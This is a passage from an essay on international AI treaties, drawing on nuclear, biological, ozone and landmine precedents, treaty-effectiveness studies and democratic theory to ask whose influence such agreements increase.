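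A second-best model could still be valuable in negotiations. Suppose that access to the best American system is worth 10 a year to a group of allies and costs the United States nothing to provide. If the two sides split the gain equally, allies with no fallback pay 5. If the allies own a system worth 6, the deal adds only 4, and they pay 2. That saving of 3 a year is the most they should spend on the fallback for bargaining alone. Open-weight models could provide some of the same benefit more cheaply, as long as companies keep publishing them.

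Forethought's essay advises middle powers against a pooled project, arguing that they probably could not catch up. If they did catch up, the project would give them much more weight in treaty talks, but it would also add another frontier developer to the race, giving inspectors another laboratory to monitor and the United States and China another rival to fear.

### Pressing members one by one

All three strategies are vulnerable to separate deals, because a superpower that can win over a few members of a coalition doesn't have to satisfy the rest.

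Suppose that ten countries threaten to withhold supplies unless the United States accepts a limit on training, and that the threat works if at least eight of them hold firm. Success is worth 2 to each country, or 20 in total. The first two countries the United States approaches will each accept a small favour to drop out if they expect the rest to hold firm, because they will still benefit from the others' success. The third will want more than 2, because the threat fails if it leaves. The United States can therefore defeat a demand worth 20 with favours worth little more than 2. It may be able to offer even less if it can convince each country that the others are about to give in, since no country wants to face American retaliation for a lost cause.

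In 2023 the Netherlands and Japan restricted exports of chipmaking equipment to China after the United States pressed them to. The EU negotiates tariffs as a bloc, but each member state issues its own export licences, so American officials could raise the sales of ASML, a Dutch equipment maker, directly with the Dutch government.

The United States is organizing the same suppliers through the San Francisco Declaration, signed on 15 November 2026. Nine countries joined it: Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and Britain. All belong to Pax Silica, a US-led technology supply chain initiative that began in December 2025. Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission were due to sign the following week, according to News' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026), which cites the Financial Times.

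Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) reprints the Declaration. The signatories say they share an interest in protecting sensitive technologies and critical infrastructure, and they plan working groups on subjects such as supply chains and security. They accept no legal duties. The Declaration mentions "mutually beneficial access to emerging technologies", but it doesn't guarantee anyone AI models or chips.

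The Declaration probably strengthens Washington's position more than its partners'. It commits them politically to keeping sensitive technology away from "hostile actors", and a government that has signed it will find it harder to threaten to supply China. Asked about the Declaration, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson said that China opposed closed and exclusive groupings, VOA reported. But the partners now have a forum where the owners of several chokepoints meet regularly, and they could use it to ask jointly for the access that the Declaration mentions. Signing it also hasn't stopped them from supporting other plans. Singapore, for example, joined seven weeks after raising the idea of a UN convention.

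Coalition members can raise what Washington must offer to win a separate deal. In the example above, the other members stand to gain far more than 2 between them, so they could outbid an American offer to the decisive country. They could also agree in advance to share the losses from any retaliation. A 2023 EU law lets the bloc answer economic pressure on one member state with joint countermeasures, such as tariffs or limits on market access. A wider coalition would need a similar promise from countries that have no common market and, in several cases, rely on American troops.

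## What earlier treaties did to the influence of their members

Governments have tried most of these strategies on other dangerous technologies, and writers on AI treaties often cite six of those attempts. For example, in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) draws on nuclear, biological and environmental treaties to work out how limits on AI might end. A government can comply fully with a treaty and still have no effect on what others do, so each case is worth examining for influence as well as compliance.

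### The Baruch Plan

In 1946 the United States, the only country with atomic bombs, offered to give them up under a system of international control. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, trace how this offer became official policy. A State Department committee, advised by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, concluded that inspections alone would not stop an arms race. It proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would own the world's fissionable raw materials and run every dangerous facility. The authority would spread its plants among several countries, so that no state would hold them all if the system collapsed.

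Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented the plan to the UN in June 1946, made the terms harder for Moscow to accept. Under his terms, no great power could veto decisions on atomic matters, and violators would face "immediate, swift, and sure punishment", possibly including atomic attack. The process would begin with a survey of Soviet resources, while the United States would give up little in the early stages and could still cancel the plan. Zaidi and Dafoe describe this as a hidden American veto.

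A few days later the Soviet Union proposed nearly the opposite. Every country would destroy its atomic weapons within three months of the treaty taking effect, each state would punish violations under its own laws, and the Security Council veto would remain. The United States would have had to disarm early, with little assurance that nobody else was building a bomb.

Ten of the twelve members of the UN's atomic commission supported the American plan in December 1946. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a veto. The count helps explain the Soviet position, because with ten members reliably voting the other way, the Soviet Union could not have changed a decision without a veto. Zaidi and Dafoe think the veto was probably worthless, since the only real response to a serious violation was the threat of war. Their argument is convincing for punishing violations, but less so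 for the proposed authority's routine decisions, such as where to build its plants.

The failure left each government free to build nuclear weapons, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, ending a four-year American monopoly. The monopoly had brought Washington less influence than it expected. Zaidi and Dafoe report that Secretary of State James Byrnes accepted a cooperative approach in late 1945 after finding that the bomb wasn't helping him in talks with the Soviets.

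*Cold War to Code War*, by ControlAI, a group that campaigns for limits on AI, concludes from this history that countries resist giving up sovereignty even when humanity would benefit. The history is weak evidence for this, because there were many other obstacles to agreement. The two governments distrusted each other, had conflicting interests around the world, and by mid-1946 were negotiating largely for propaganda. Zaidi and Dafoe also warn that this is a single case, and that one large shock might have changed the outcome. The case does show that the leading power can seriously consider giving up its lead.

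However, the conditions were unusual because the destruction of Hiroshima and Nagasaki had made the danger obvious, governments rather than companies owned the technology, and the world economy did not yet depend on it. Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026), a blog post, suggests that partial, targeted enforcement may be more feasible than a single monopoly on a dangerous technology. Governments eventually took the partial approach with nuclear weapons.

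### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, the five countries that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 may keep their weapons. All other members promise never to acquire any and let the International Atomic Energy Agency inspect their nuclear sites. In return, they get access to civilian nuclear technology and a promise in Article VI, with no deadline, that all parties will negotiate in good faith towards disarmament.

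Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), members without nuclear weapons gained a good deal of influence over one another, since each could stay unarmed at less risk when its neighbours accepted the same inspections. The five nuclear powers promised to pursue negotiations on disarmament, and the treaty's limited term gave the other members one way to press them to keep that promise. The treaty took effect in 1970 for 25 years, after which a majority of members could extend it indefinitely or for fixed periods.

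They used this leverage in 1995, when they agreed to extend the treaty permanently in exchange for a stronger system of reviews, a commitment to finish negotiating a ban on nuclear tests by 1996, and a resolution calling for a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction. Diplomats completed the test ban on time, but it has never taken effect because several states, including the United States, haven't ratified it. The United States also blocked agreement at the 2015 review conference over a proposal to hold talks on the Middle East zone, according to the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026).

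The members can't use that leverage again. If they had extended the treaty for another 25 years instead, they could have bargained again in 2020. But threatening to let it lapse was always risky for them, because a lapse would also have ended the assurance that their neighbours would stay unarmed.

Members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) still have the review conference, held about every five years, but it can adopt a final document only if nobody objects. They last adopted one in 2010, according to Jiji Press' *NPT Review Conference Ends without Final Document* (2026). In May 2026 the conference failed to do so for the third time in a row. Diplomats told the Arms Control Association that the United States insisted on a sentence saying that Iran could never seek nuclear weapons. Iran rejected it and objected that the draft no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on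 nuclear sites under international inspection.

Before talks on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty collapsed, negotiators removed a direct call for the United States and Russia to start negotiating a new treaty limiting their arsenals, according to Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026). *The fault lines that persist six months on* (Khotcholava, 2026) finds the same divisions over disarmament, proliferation and peaceful uses of nuclear energy in November. Any of the Non-Proliferation Treaty's 191 parties can block a final document, but even an agreed document would not make a nuclear power disarm.

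Only North Korea has left the treaty, according to *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. It withdrew in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. Finke notes that the UN doesn't recognize the withdrawal as legitimate, but North Korea still has the weapons. It has faced severe sanctions because of them, but it has also gained attention that it never had as a member, including three meetings between its leader and President Trump in 2018 and 2019.

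An AI treaty modelled on the NPT would need a dividing line between its two tiers of members. The NPT's line was clear because everyone knew which states had exploded a nuclear bomb by 1967. For AI, *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reports that published proposals would start regulating models at anywhere from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ training operations, a ten-thousandfold range. Inspectors would also have a harder job, because the same chips can serve customers or train a forbidden model, whereas most power stations use uranium enriched to about 5 per cent and bombs typically need about 90 per cent.

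### Arms limits between the superpowers

The United States and the Soviet Union, and later Russia, limited their largest nuclear forces through a series of bilateral agreements.

| Agreement | Signed | Main limit | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty | 1972 | Two missile defence sites each, reduced to one in 1974, with up to 100 interceptors per site | The United States withdrew in 2002 |
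| SALT I interim agreement | 1972 | Roughly the existing number of missile launchers | It expired in 1977 |
| SALT II | 1979 | 2,400 missile launchers and bombers each, falling to 2,250 | The United States never ratified it and abandoned its limits in 1986 |
| START I | 1991 | 6,000 warheads each | It expired in 2009 |
| New START | 2010 | 1,550 deployed warheads each | It expired in February 2026 |

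Mahmood points to the identical caps in SALT II, START and New START as evidence that arms control works only between equals. The 1972 interim agreement, a partial exception, allowed the Soviet Union about 1,600 land-based launchers and the United States 1,054, because the Americans were ahead in bombers and in fitting several warheads to one missile. Many senators disliked the unequal numbers, and Congress then asked that future treaties give the United States no lower limits than the Soviet Union, which is partly why later caps were equal. This history suggests that rivals need a rough overall balance but can reach it with different limits for each side. That could help negotiators if one country leads in AI models and another in, say, energy or robotics.

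The United States and Russia each gained some influence over the other's nuclear arsenal by accepting limits on its own. Under New START, each could carry out up to 18 inspections a year on the other's territory, and together they made more than 300. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic, and Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in 2023. The United States could still count Russian missile silos by satellite, but it couldn't see how many warheads each missile carried.

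This influence lasted only while both powers wanted the deal. By 2002 Russia was much weaker than the Soviet Union had been and could not stop the United States from leaving the ABM Treaty to build missile defences. Russia responded by abandoning START II, a 1993 agreement that would have cut warheads further but never took effect.

Other countries had no vote on these limits, although a nuclear war would have killed many of their citizens. They still benefited from the limits. The world had about 70,000 nuclear warheads in the mid-1980s and 12,241 in January 2025, according to figures from a Stockholm research institute that Geo News cites. Treaties account for only part of the fall, since the Cold War ended and both governments also made large cuts without a treaty. The United States and Russia still own about 90 per cent of the remaining warheads.

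A similar US-Chinese pact on AI could make other countries safer but give them just as little say in its terms. It might also be less stable. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that once a country can retaliate after any attack, more nuclear weapons add little strategic value, so a few hundred extra warheads hardly matter. They see no obvious point at which more capable AI would stop being useful, so a small violation of an AI pact could give a country a much larger advantage.

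### The Biological Weapons Convention

Members of the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 promise never to develop, make or stockpile biological weapons. The treaty provides for no inspectors. A state that suspects another of breaking the treaty can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had the power to veto any investigation.

The Soviet Union was among the first to join the Biological Weapons Convention, but it then greatly expanded its secret weapons programme, which came to employ tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66. Soviet officials blamed bad meat, and Western governments suspected otherwise but could not prove it. A senior scientist who defected to Britain in 1989 revealed how large the programme was, and Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted its existence in 1992.

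The Soviet Union broke the Biological Weapons Convention for nearly two decades while remaining a member, the outcome that opponents of an AI treaty fear. But it's hard to find any influence that it gained by cheating. A weapon can't deter or intimidate a rival that doesn't know about it, and the United States already had nuclear weapons to deter a biological attack. President Nixon had ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969, three years before the treaty, because his advisers saw little military use for it. The United States therefore gave up very little by signing.

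Members later tried to add inspections. The talks collapsed in 2001, when the United States rejected the draft because it said inspections would miss cheaters and expose commercial and defence secrets. New duties would probably be hard to agree on today as well, according to *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids*, a 2026 paper on screening orders for synthetic DNA.

A secret AI breakout could be much more valuable, because a government could use its results openly in research, industry or cyber operations without revealing how it had trained the system. But a large training cluster is harder to hide than a laboratory. The convention is therefore a better guide to rules on AI research than to a limit on very large training runs.

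### The Montreal Protocol

Of the earlier treaties, the Montreal Protocol of 1987 did the most to give poorer countries a say. It limits chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which were used as refrigerants and in spray cans, and other chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. It originally required rich members to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the 1990s and gave most developing countries ten more years. It could take effect only once at least 11 states, together representing two-thirds of the world's consumption of the controlled chemicals, had ratified it.

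Members also agreed to stop buying CFCs from non-members and later to stop selling to them. A country that stayed out would find fewer buyers for its CFCs and, eventually, for products made with them. China and India still refused to join at first. They expected their use of refrigerators to grow quickly and did not want to pay for a problem that rich countries had caused.

China and India gained bargaining power by initially refusing to join the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals, because their future emissions could have cancelled out much of the reduction elsewhere. In 1990 the rich members agreed to create a fund to pay for the switch to other chemicals. China joined the treaty in 1991 and India in 1992. The fund has since approved more than $4 billion for projects in developing countries.

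The fund's donors provide all its money but share control of it with developing countries. Its executive committee has seven members from each group. If the committee can't reach consensus, a decision needs two-thirds of the votes and a majority within each group, so any four members from the same group can block it. This is much more equal than the system at the International Monetary Fund, where voting power depends on financial contributions.

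Members can also vote, by a similar double majority, to tighten the limits on chemicals the Montreal Protocol already covers, and the change binds even those who voted against it. In practice they have decided by consensus. Every UN member has joined, and production of the main ozone-depleting chemicals has fallen by about 99 per cent.

Compliance with the Montreal Protocol hasn't been perfect. In 2018 scientists reported an unexpected rise in emissions of CFC-11, a banned chemical, and later traced much of it to eastern China. The emissions fell sharply after the discovery. The scientists detected the rise by measuring the gas in the air, without needing to enter any factory.

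A forbidden training run releases nothing comparable to the CFCs that escape into the atmosphere. Advanced AI also has no ready substitute, whereas chemical companies were already developing alternatives to CFCs and expected to profit from them. And no government believed that it could dominate its rivals by making more CFCs. The Montreal Protocol is good evidence that trade measures, money and a fair share of the votes can bring reluctant countries into a treaty, but much weaker evidence that they can bring in countries that expect to gain enormously by staying out.

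### The landmine ban and the nuclear ban

Middle powers and citizens' groups wrote the 1997 treaty against anti-personnel landmines largely without the great powers. Earlier UN talks had produced only partial restrictions, because they required consensus and the large military powers wanted to keep their mines. In October 1996 Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited governments to sign a complete ban within 14 months. The International Campaign to Ban Landmines, a coalition of private groups, helped plan the treaty talks and took part in them.

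The final negotiations on the Mine Ban Treaty, in Oslo, allowed decisions by a two-thirds majority. The United States asked for exceptions, including one for the mines that protected South Korea. The other governments refused, and the United States didn't sign. If the talks had required consensus, it could have stopped the treaty or weakened it for everyone.

By December 1997, 122 countries had signed the Mine Ban Treaty, which prohibits antipersonnel mines. Members have since destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines. The legal trade in these mines has almost disappeared, even though the United States, Russia, China and India never joined. This decline is some evidence that members influenced outsiders, although the United States had already stopped its exports in 1992.

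The influence had clear limits. Russia has used mines on a huge scale in Ukraine since 2022, and in 2024 the United States agreed to supply mines to Ukraine, a member of the treaty. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, which all border Russia or its ally Belarus, had given up mines while Russia kept them. As the threat from Russia grew, they left the treaty between December 2025 and February 2026.

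Many of the same governments and campaigners then applied the method to nuclear weapons. In 2017, 122 states voted to adopt a treaty banning them, and more than 70 have since joined. The nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the talks, and none of them has joined, nor has any NATO member. Supporters hope that the treaty will slowly make nuclear weapons as disreputable as landmines. No nuclear power has yet given up a warhead because of the ban, though nine years is a short time to judge by.

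The mine ban and the nuclear ban differ in how much members achieve through their own restraint. A country that clears its minefields protects its own people whatever Russia does, while a country that never had nuclear weapons changes very little by renouncing them. An AI treaty among states without frontier developers would resemble the nuclear ban, unless its members also used trade measures or their position in the chip supply chain.

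### What 224 evaluations found

Six cases can't show how treaties usually perform, particularly because writers tend to choose famous successes and failures. In *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*, Hoffman, Baral and colleagues (2022) tried to determine this by combining every quantitative evaluation they could find. Hoffman writes for Democracy Without Borders that his team searched 11 databases and 24,096 records and found 224 evaluations. According to Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work*, only about 82 of these gave enough detail for a meta-analysis, which pools the results of many studies, and the team analysed 53 treaties.

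The evaluations measured outcomes as different as trade and child labour, so the researchers converted each result into a Z-statistic to make them comparable. This is usually the estimated effect divided by its standard error, a measure of the estimate's uncertainty. A treaty that cut deaths by 20 per cent, with a standard error of 10 percentage points, would score 2, the same as a treaty that cut them by 2 per cent with a standard error of 1 point. The score is therefore a better guide to whether a treaty had a detectable effect than to how large the effect was.

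Trade and finance treaties consistently achieved what their members intended. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian matters, the sea and security had no statistically significant effect in the intended direction. The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child had the worst results, with more child labour and worse human rights practices among its members. Poirier and Hoffman, in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, suggest that repressive governments may sign such treaties for the diplomatic rewards, knowing they will face few consequences for breaking them.

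Outside trade and finance, enforcement, such as financial sanctions or the threat of expulsion, was the only feature of a treaty's design that seemed to improve its results. Provisions for complaints, oversight and transparency made no measurable difference. Treaties from smaller forums also seemed to do better, especially those with fewer than about five countries. *International law's effects on health and its social determinants* had already set out the plan to compare policy areas, enforcement and numbers of members, which makes it less likely that the researchers went looking for striking patterns afterwards.

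This result gives diplomats a good reason to include penalties in an AI treaty, but it doesn't establish that a security treaty with strict inspections would fail. Oversight in many human rights treaties means a committee that reads governments' own reports, which is very different from inspecting a data centre. The study also covers only multilateral treaties, so it leaves out New START and the other bilateral arms limits, which are the closest precedents for a US-Chinese pact. And a finding of no significant effect can mean that too few good studies exist, as Poirier and Hoffman acknowledge for some policy areas.

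Evaluations found larger effects when they measured from a treaty's signing than from its ratification or entry into force. Poirier and Hoffman think that negotiating and signing may change governments' behaviour more than the later legal steps do. Another explanation, from *Before ratification*, is that a state sometimes changes its policies early to persuade a partner country to ratify. A study that begins at ratification would not attribute those changes to the treaty.

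### States that already mean to comply

Nearly every study of this kind also has what researchers call the selection problem. States choose whether to join a treaty, and many join treaties they would have obeyed anyway, as the United States did with the Biological Weapons Convention.

Suppose, with invented figures, that 80 of 100 states have no interest in nuclear weapons and the other 20 want them. All 80 join a treaty against the weapons, but only 4 of the 20 do. Half of the states that want the weapons start a programme, among members and non-members alike. A researcher who compared the two groups would find programmes in 2 of the 84 members (2.4 per cent) and 8 of the 16 non-members (50 per cent), although the treaty had not stopped any state from starting one.

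States with more reason to want nuclear weapons have been less likely to join regional treaties banning them. Fuhrmann and Li, in *Legalizing Nuclear Abandonment*, studied the 109 states that could join these treaties. They found that states were less likely to ratify if they had military conflicts or nuclear resources, both of which could lead a government to want the bomb.

Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to correct for this in a 2016 study of the NPT, described in CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*. They estimated how likely each country was to ratify the treaty in each year, then compared members with non-members that were very similar on this and other measures. The estimated chance that a country was pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year was 6.65 per cent for non-members and 1.14 per cent for members.

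Of 13 earlier quantitative studies that Fuhrmann and Lupu reviewed, six linked the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty to less proliferation and seven found mixed results or no significant relationship. Their own matching design is stronger than a simple comparison, but it can only account for what researchers can observe, and a government that wants nuclear weapons has reason to hide it. They found that a hidden difference between members and nonmembers would have to be quite large to reverse their finding that the treaty reduced proliferation.

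CSIS explains the remaining doubt about how much the NPT achieved by describing three types of member. The first never wanted nuclear weapons and gives up nothing by joining. The second wants them but joins under pressure from allies, and inspections then restrain it. In the third, new leaders want the weapons but inherit their predecessors' promise and fear the consequences of expelling the inspectors. The treaty restrains only the second and third types, but all three have reason to appear as if they never wanted the weapons. Researchers cannot observe history without the NPT or assign membership at random, so they may never be able to determine the treaty's effect statistically.

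Treaties can be useful despite selection. *Constraining Power of International Treaties* (2005) argues that joining is usually burdensome, so a government that doesn't intend to comply will generally stay out. Kaplow (2015) argues that treaties can matter even if they only reveal which states want what, because others can act on that information. In an assurance game over AI, a treaty could reassure two governments that would both rather stop, but only if joining it is burdensome, since a government planning a breakout could also sign a treaty that was easy to join.

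### Compliance and influence

These studies mostly measure compliance or progress toward a treaty's aims, and neither shows how much influence each member had. Most NPT members without nuclear weapons have kept their promise not to acquire them, yet they couldn't preserve even a request for new US-Russian talks in the 2026 draft. The governments that wrote the landmine ban had much influence over its text, less over other members' conduct and even less over Russia's. China and India gained influence over the Montreal Protocol by refusing to join until its terms improved, though a study of compliance might count those years as a failure.

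Few researchers have tried to measure influence itself. *Latent influence networks in global environmental politics* comes close by estimating how one country's decision to ratify a treaty affects the decisions of others. In its model, American ratification of the UN climate convention in 1992 changed the chance that Mexico and Russia would join a convention on desertification by 2000, and even that Brazil would join the landmine ban. In some cases, one country's ratification made another's less likely. The estimates cover only ratification, so they can't show whether a member affects how other governments behave after they join.

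## Whether citizens gain influence when their government signs

Citizens don't automatically gain influence when their government gains influence over other governments. In an earlier example, a state tripled its influence by joining a pact, but its citizens' influence halved, because public opinion determined 60 per cent of the state's decisions at home and only 10 per cent of its votes in the pact. Political theorists disagree about how common such losses are and whether they make a country less democratic.

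### Dahl's dilemma

A larger political unit can deal with problems that are too large for a smaller one, but each citizen has less say in it. The American political scientist Robert Dahl described this trade-off in *A Democratic Dilemma*, an article in Political Science Quarterly (1994).

Suppose people voted directly on a ban on dangerous AI, each as likely to vote yes as no. In a country with 5 million voters, a single vote would decide the result in about one referendum in 2,800. In a worldwide referendum with 5 billion voters, the figure would be about one in 89,000. The chance is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of voters, so with 1,000 times as many voters it is only about 32 times smaller.

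If the national ban cut the risk of catastrophe by 1 percentage point and the worldwide ban cut it by 15, this citizen would have about half as much influence in the larger vote as in the national one. A citizen of a country with 100 million voters would have about twice as much in the larger vote as in their national one. But a small country acting alone would probably reduce the risk by far less than 1 point, and the smaller that reduction, the better the larger vote is for its citizens by comparison.

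Under a treaty, ministers and diplomats decide on voters' behalf, which could weaken citizens' influence further. Dayican, Denters and van der Kolk report that, in response to opposition to the Maastricht Treaty on European union, Dahl wanted citizens to have more control over smaller matters that affect their daily lives. On this approach, residents could decide whether to allow a data centre nearby, but they would have no say over which AI models a company trains there.

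Røiseland and Vabo, who study local government, question whether the trade-off is as strict as Dahl thought. They argue it may hold for elected institutions but is doubtful where citizens also take part through networks outside elections. Campaigners had that kind of access to the landmine talks. Whether they would have it in AI talks depends on the governments running them.

### The case that treaties can strengthen democracy

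Keohane, Macedo and Moravcsik, in *Democracy-Enhancing Multilateralism* (2009), reply that critics of international bodies expect too much of democracy at home, where national parliaments often serve well-organized interests at the public's expense. They argue that besides allowing direct participation, a democracy has to restrain special interests, protect minorities and let people debate on the basis of good information, so an international body can reduce participation and still make a country more democratic overall.

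Their main example is trade. Members of the US Congress used to support tariffs for one another's local industries, which led to the record tariffs of 1930. From 1934 Congress let the president negotiate mutual tariff cuts with other countries. This gave exporters a reason to lobby against American tariffs, because lowering them would open foreign markets. Consumers, who had been too scattered to organize, also benefited.

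In AI, similarly, a few companies expect large profits from rapid development, while the risks fall on everyone. A treaty that foreign rivals also kept would take away the companies' usual argument against limits, which is that those rivals would get ahead.

Companies can also influence the international rules. The World Trade Organization's rules on drug patents, for instance, made AIDS medicines too expensive for many people in poor countries. Keohane and colleagues point out that governments relaxed the rules in 2001 after a public outcry. But governments had agreed to those rules seven years earlier, in 1994, and a mistake in an AI treaty could do a lot of damage in that time.

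The evidence on rights is also mixed. By the time of the article, the European Court of Human Rights had issued more than 8,000 judgments, and complainants had won about 80 per cent of the cases. But UN anti-terrorism measures after 2001 led European states to freeze the assets of about 450 people and institutions without any of the usual legal safeguards. A treaty that restricted named AI researchers would create the same danger unless the researchers could appeal to an independent court.

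Keohane and colleagues suggest three conditions that make international bodies more likely to help democracy:

- Countries with well-functioning democratic institutions predominate among the members.
- Civil society groups, such as campaigners and professional associations, take part, which makes up for some of the lost participation.
- The member country is large and diverse. Citizens of small, homogeneous countries have more direct influence to lose, though they may find it easier to hold their government to account.

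They offer these conditions as conjectures for others to test. They also require proper consent at home, and say a body that kept overriding an informed and fairly represented public would be undemocratic even if it meant well. In their view, the United States met this standard when Congress approved membership of the World Trade Organization in 1994. They also cite Bob Dole's defeat in the 1996 presidential election as public confirmation. This is much weaker evidence, because voters had many other reasons to prefer Bill Clinton.

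MacAskill's AGI project would meet the condition about democratic members, because all nine founders are democracies. MIRI's draft would not, since it puts the United States and China jointly in charge.

Gartzke and Naoi (2011), in *Multilateralism and Democracy*, accept that international organizations can improve people's welfare but doubt that they improve democratic procedures. They think these organizations can harm democracy because they are highly political, not because they are remote or run by experts. The objection is important for AI because a treaty that prevented a catastrophe would greatly benefit citizens, but would not give them influence if their government had made the decision without them.

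### The power to say no

Citizens have the most control over a treaty when their government needs approval for it at home. *Diplomacy and domestic politics* (Putnam, 1988) describes such negotiations as a two-level game, in which a leader bargains both with foreign governments and with legislators, interest groups and others at home who can block the result. Putnam uses the term "win-set" for all the agreements that would win approval in a country. A deal is possible only if the two countries' win-sets overlap.

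Suppose two countries are negotiating how many inspections a year country B must accept. Country A's legislature will reject any treaty with fewer than 20, and B's will reject any with more than 60. The negotiators can agree on any number in between, and might settle on 40. If B's constitution requires a two-thirds majority, which lowers the legislature's limit to 40, they might settle on 30. B gains because its negotiators can truthfully say that their legislature would reject more than 40. But if B required unanimity and the limit fell to 15, the countries could not agree at all.

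American negotiators have used the need for Senate approval to their advantage. During the talks on the Panama Canal, the US secretary of state repeatedly warned the Panamanians that at least 67 of the 100 senators had to accept the treaty. The same rule makes American promises less reliable, because a president may sincerely agree to something that the Senate then rejects. Putnam calls this involuntary defection. If the United States fails to carry out its part of an AI treaty, a rival may struggle to tell whether the president tried to comply.

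Legislators' power to veto a treaty doesn't quite give citizens a veto. Thirty-four US senators can block a treaty, and the 17 least populous states elect that many, though they contain only about 7 per cent of Americans. Governments can also avoid a vote, as when Trump and Xi reached a spoken understanding in Shenzhen that gave legislators nothing to approve or reject.

Citizens can use their country's veto themselves, as Danish voters did in June 1992, when 50.7 per cent of them rejected the Maastricht Treaty. The other governments then agreed to exempt Denmark from several parts of the treaty, including the common currency, and in 1993 Danes approved it on those terms. Danish voters had leverage because the treaty needed every member state's approval. Voters would have much less leverage over an AI treaty that did not need their country to join.

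Even with a veto, citizens have little control over what their leaders propose. One of Putnam's examples works as follows when applied to AI. Suppose that a legislature is choosing among a halt, common testing standards and no treaty:

- 45 per cent prefer the halt, then no treaty, then the standards.
- 45 per cent prefer the standards, then no treaty, then the halt.
- 10 per cent prefer the standards, then the halt, then no treaty.

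In a direct choice between the halt and the standards, the standards would win by 55 to 45. But legislators usually have to accept or reject the treaty their government has negotiated. A treaty for a halt would also pass by 55 to 45, because the last group prefers it to nothing. The leader can therefore get either treaty approved.

Leaders can also use foreign pressure to pass policies that domestic opposition would otherwise block. At the 1978 Bonn summit, West German Chancellor Helmut Schmidt agreed to spend more to stimulate the economy. He seemed reluctant in public, but Putnam reports that he privately favoured the policy and "let himself be pushed". The summit helped him overcome opposition from the finance ministry, his coalition partners and the banks. An AI treaty could similarly help a president defeat industry lobbying or adopt a policy despite public scepticism.

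### The Council of Europe's AI convention

The Council of Europe's convention on AI and human rights is a real test of whether citizens gain influence when their government signs. The Council is a human rights organization with 46 member states, separate from the European Union, and it lets non-members join its treaties. It consulted more than 200 participants in 2021 and found broad support for a binding treaty. Hoxtell (2025), in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, uses interviews and documents to reconstruct the negotiations that followed.

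The European Commission, which negotiated for the EU's members, and the United States dominated the talks, although the United States was an observer without a vote. Schwab and colleagues count eleven negotiating states from outside the Council, five of them Latin American and none African. Cameroon and Ghana became observers in 2025, after governments had adopted the text.

Civil society, universities and industry had 68 representatives in the plenary meetings. But in early 2023 governments moved the drafting to a group that only states could join. Officials told Hoxtell that this was faster and would stop negotiating positions from leaking. The group's documents were confidential, so campaigners could not consult their members about them. They also had little time to comment on the drafts they did receive. They still won some changes, including a duty to assess how AI affects human rights,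 democracy and the rule of law.

The main dispute was whether the convention should cover private companies. The Commission wanted it to cover them unless a state chose to exempt them. The United States, backed by Britain, Canada and Japan, would accept binding rules only for public bodies and companies acting on their behalf. Under the final text, each state decides whether to apply the convention's duties to other companies, but when it ratifies, it has to explain its approach to the risks those companies create.

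The two sides' positions were reversed on national security. American officials wanted the convention to cover it, partly to keep out governments that would not accept limits on their security services. The Commission had no mandate from EU governments to include national security, and the final text exempts it.

Putnam's theory explains both results fairly well. American negotiators could not promise to regulate companies because Congress had passed no general AI law, and the Commission could not go beyond its mandate. Each side got its way where its domestic limits were tightest, and the combined effect was a narrower treaty. But those limits didn't clearly come from citizens. Congress had not voted to leave companies out, and civil society groups wanted the treaty to cover both companies and national security.

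The convention requires that people be able to get information about an AI system that significantly affects their rights, and to challenge the result before a competent authority. States must also consider whether to ban particular uses. However, the convention sets no specific sanctions for governments that fail to comply, according to Computer Weekly's *UK and others sign first ‘binding’ treaty on AI and human rights*.

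The convention places no specific duty on developers of general-purpose models, partly because its drafters avoided naming particular technologies so that the text would not quickly go out of date. They regulated what people do with AI and how it affects others. Governments also resisted detailed rules on research and development, although the convention nominally covers an AI system's whole life cycle. Private companies build most of these models, so even a general duty binds them only if a state chooses to apply it to them.

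The EU and nine countries, including the United States and Britain, signed the convention when it opened in September 2024. Seven more, including Canada, Japan and Ukraine, had signed by September 2025. None of them is bound yet, because the convention takes effect only after five ratifications, at least three of them by members of the Council of Europe. The European Commission proposed in June 2025 that the EU ratify. In November 2025, Hoxtell expected enough countries to ratify for the convention to take effect, but thought the United States was highly unlikely to do so under Trump. The other governments may therefore have weakened the treaty to win over the United States without getting it to ratify.

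Most of the negotiating governments were democracies, as Keohane and colleagues recommend, but they still excluded civil society from the drafting. So a treaty among democracies can leave citizens with little influence over its terms.

### What polls and citizens' assemblies can show

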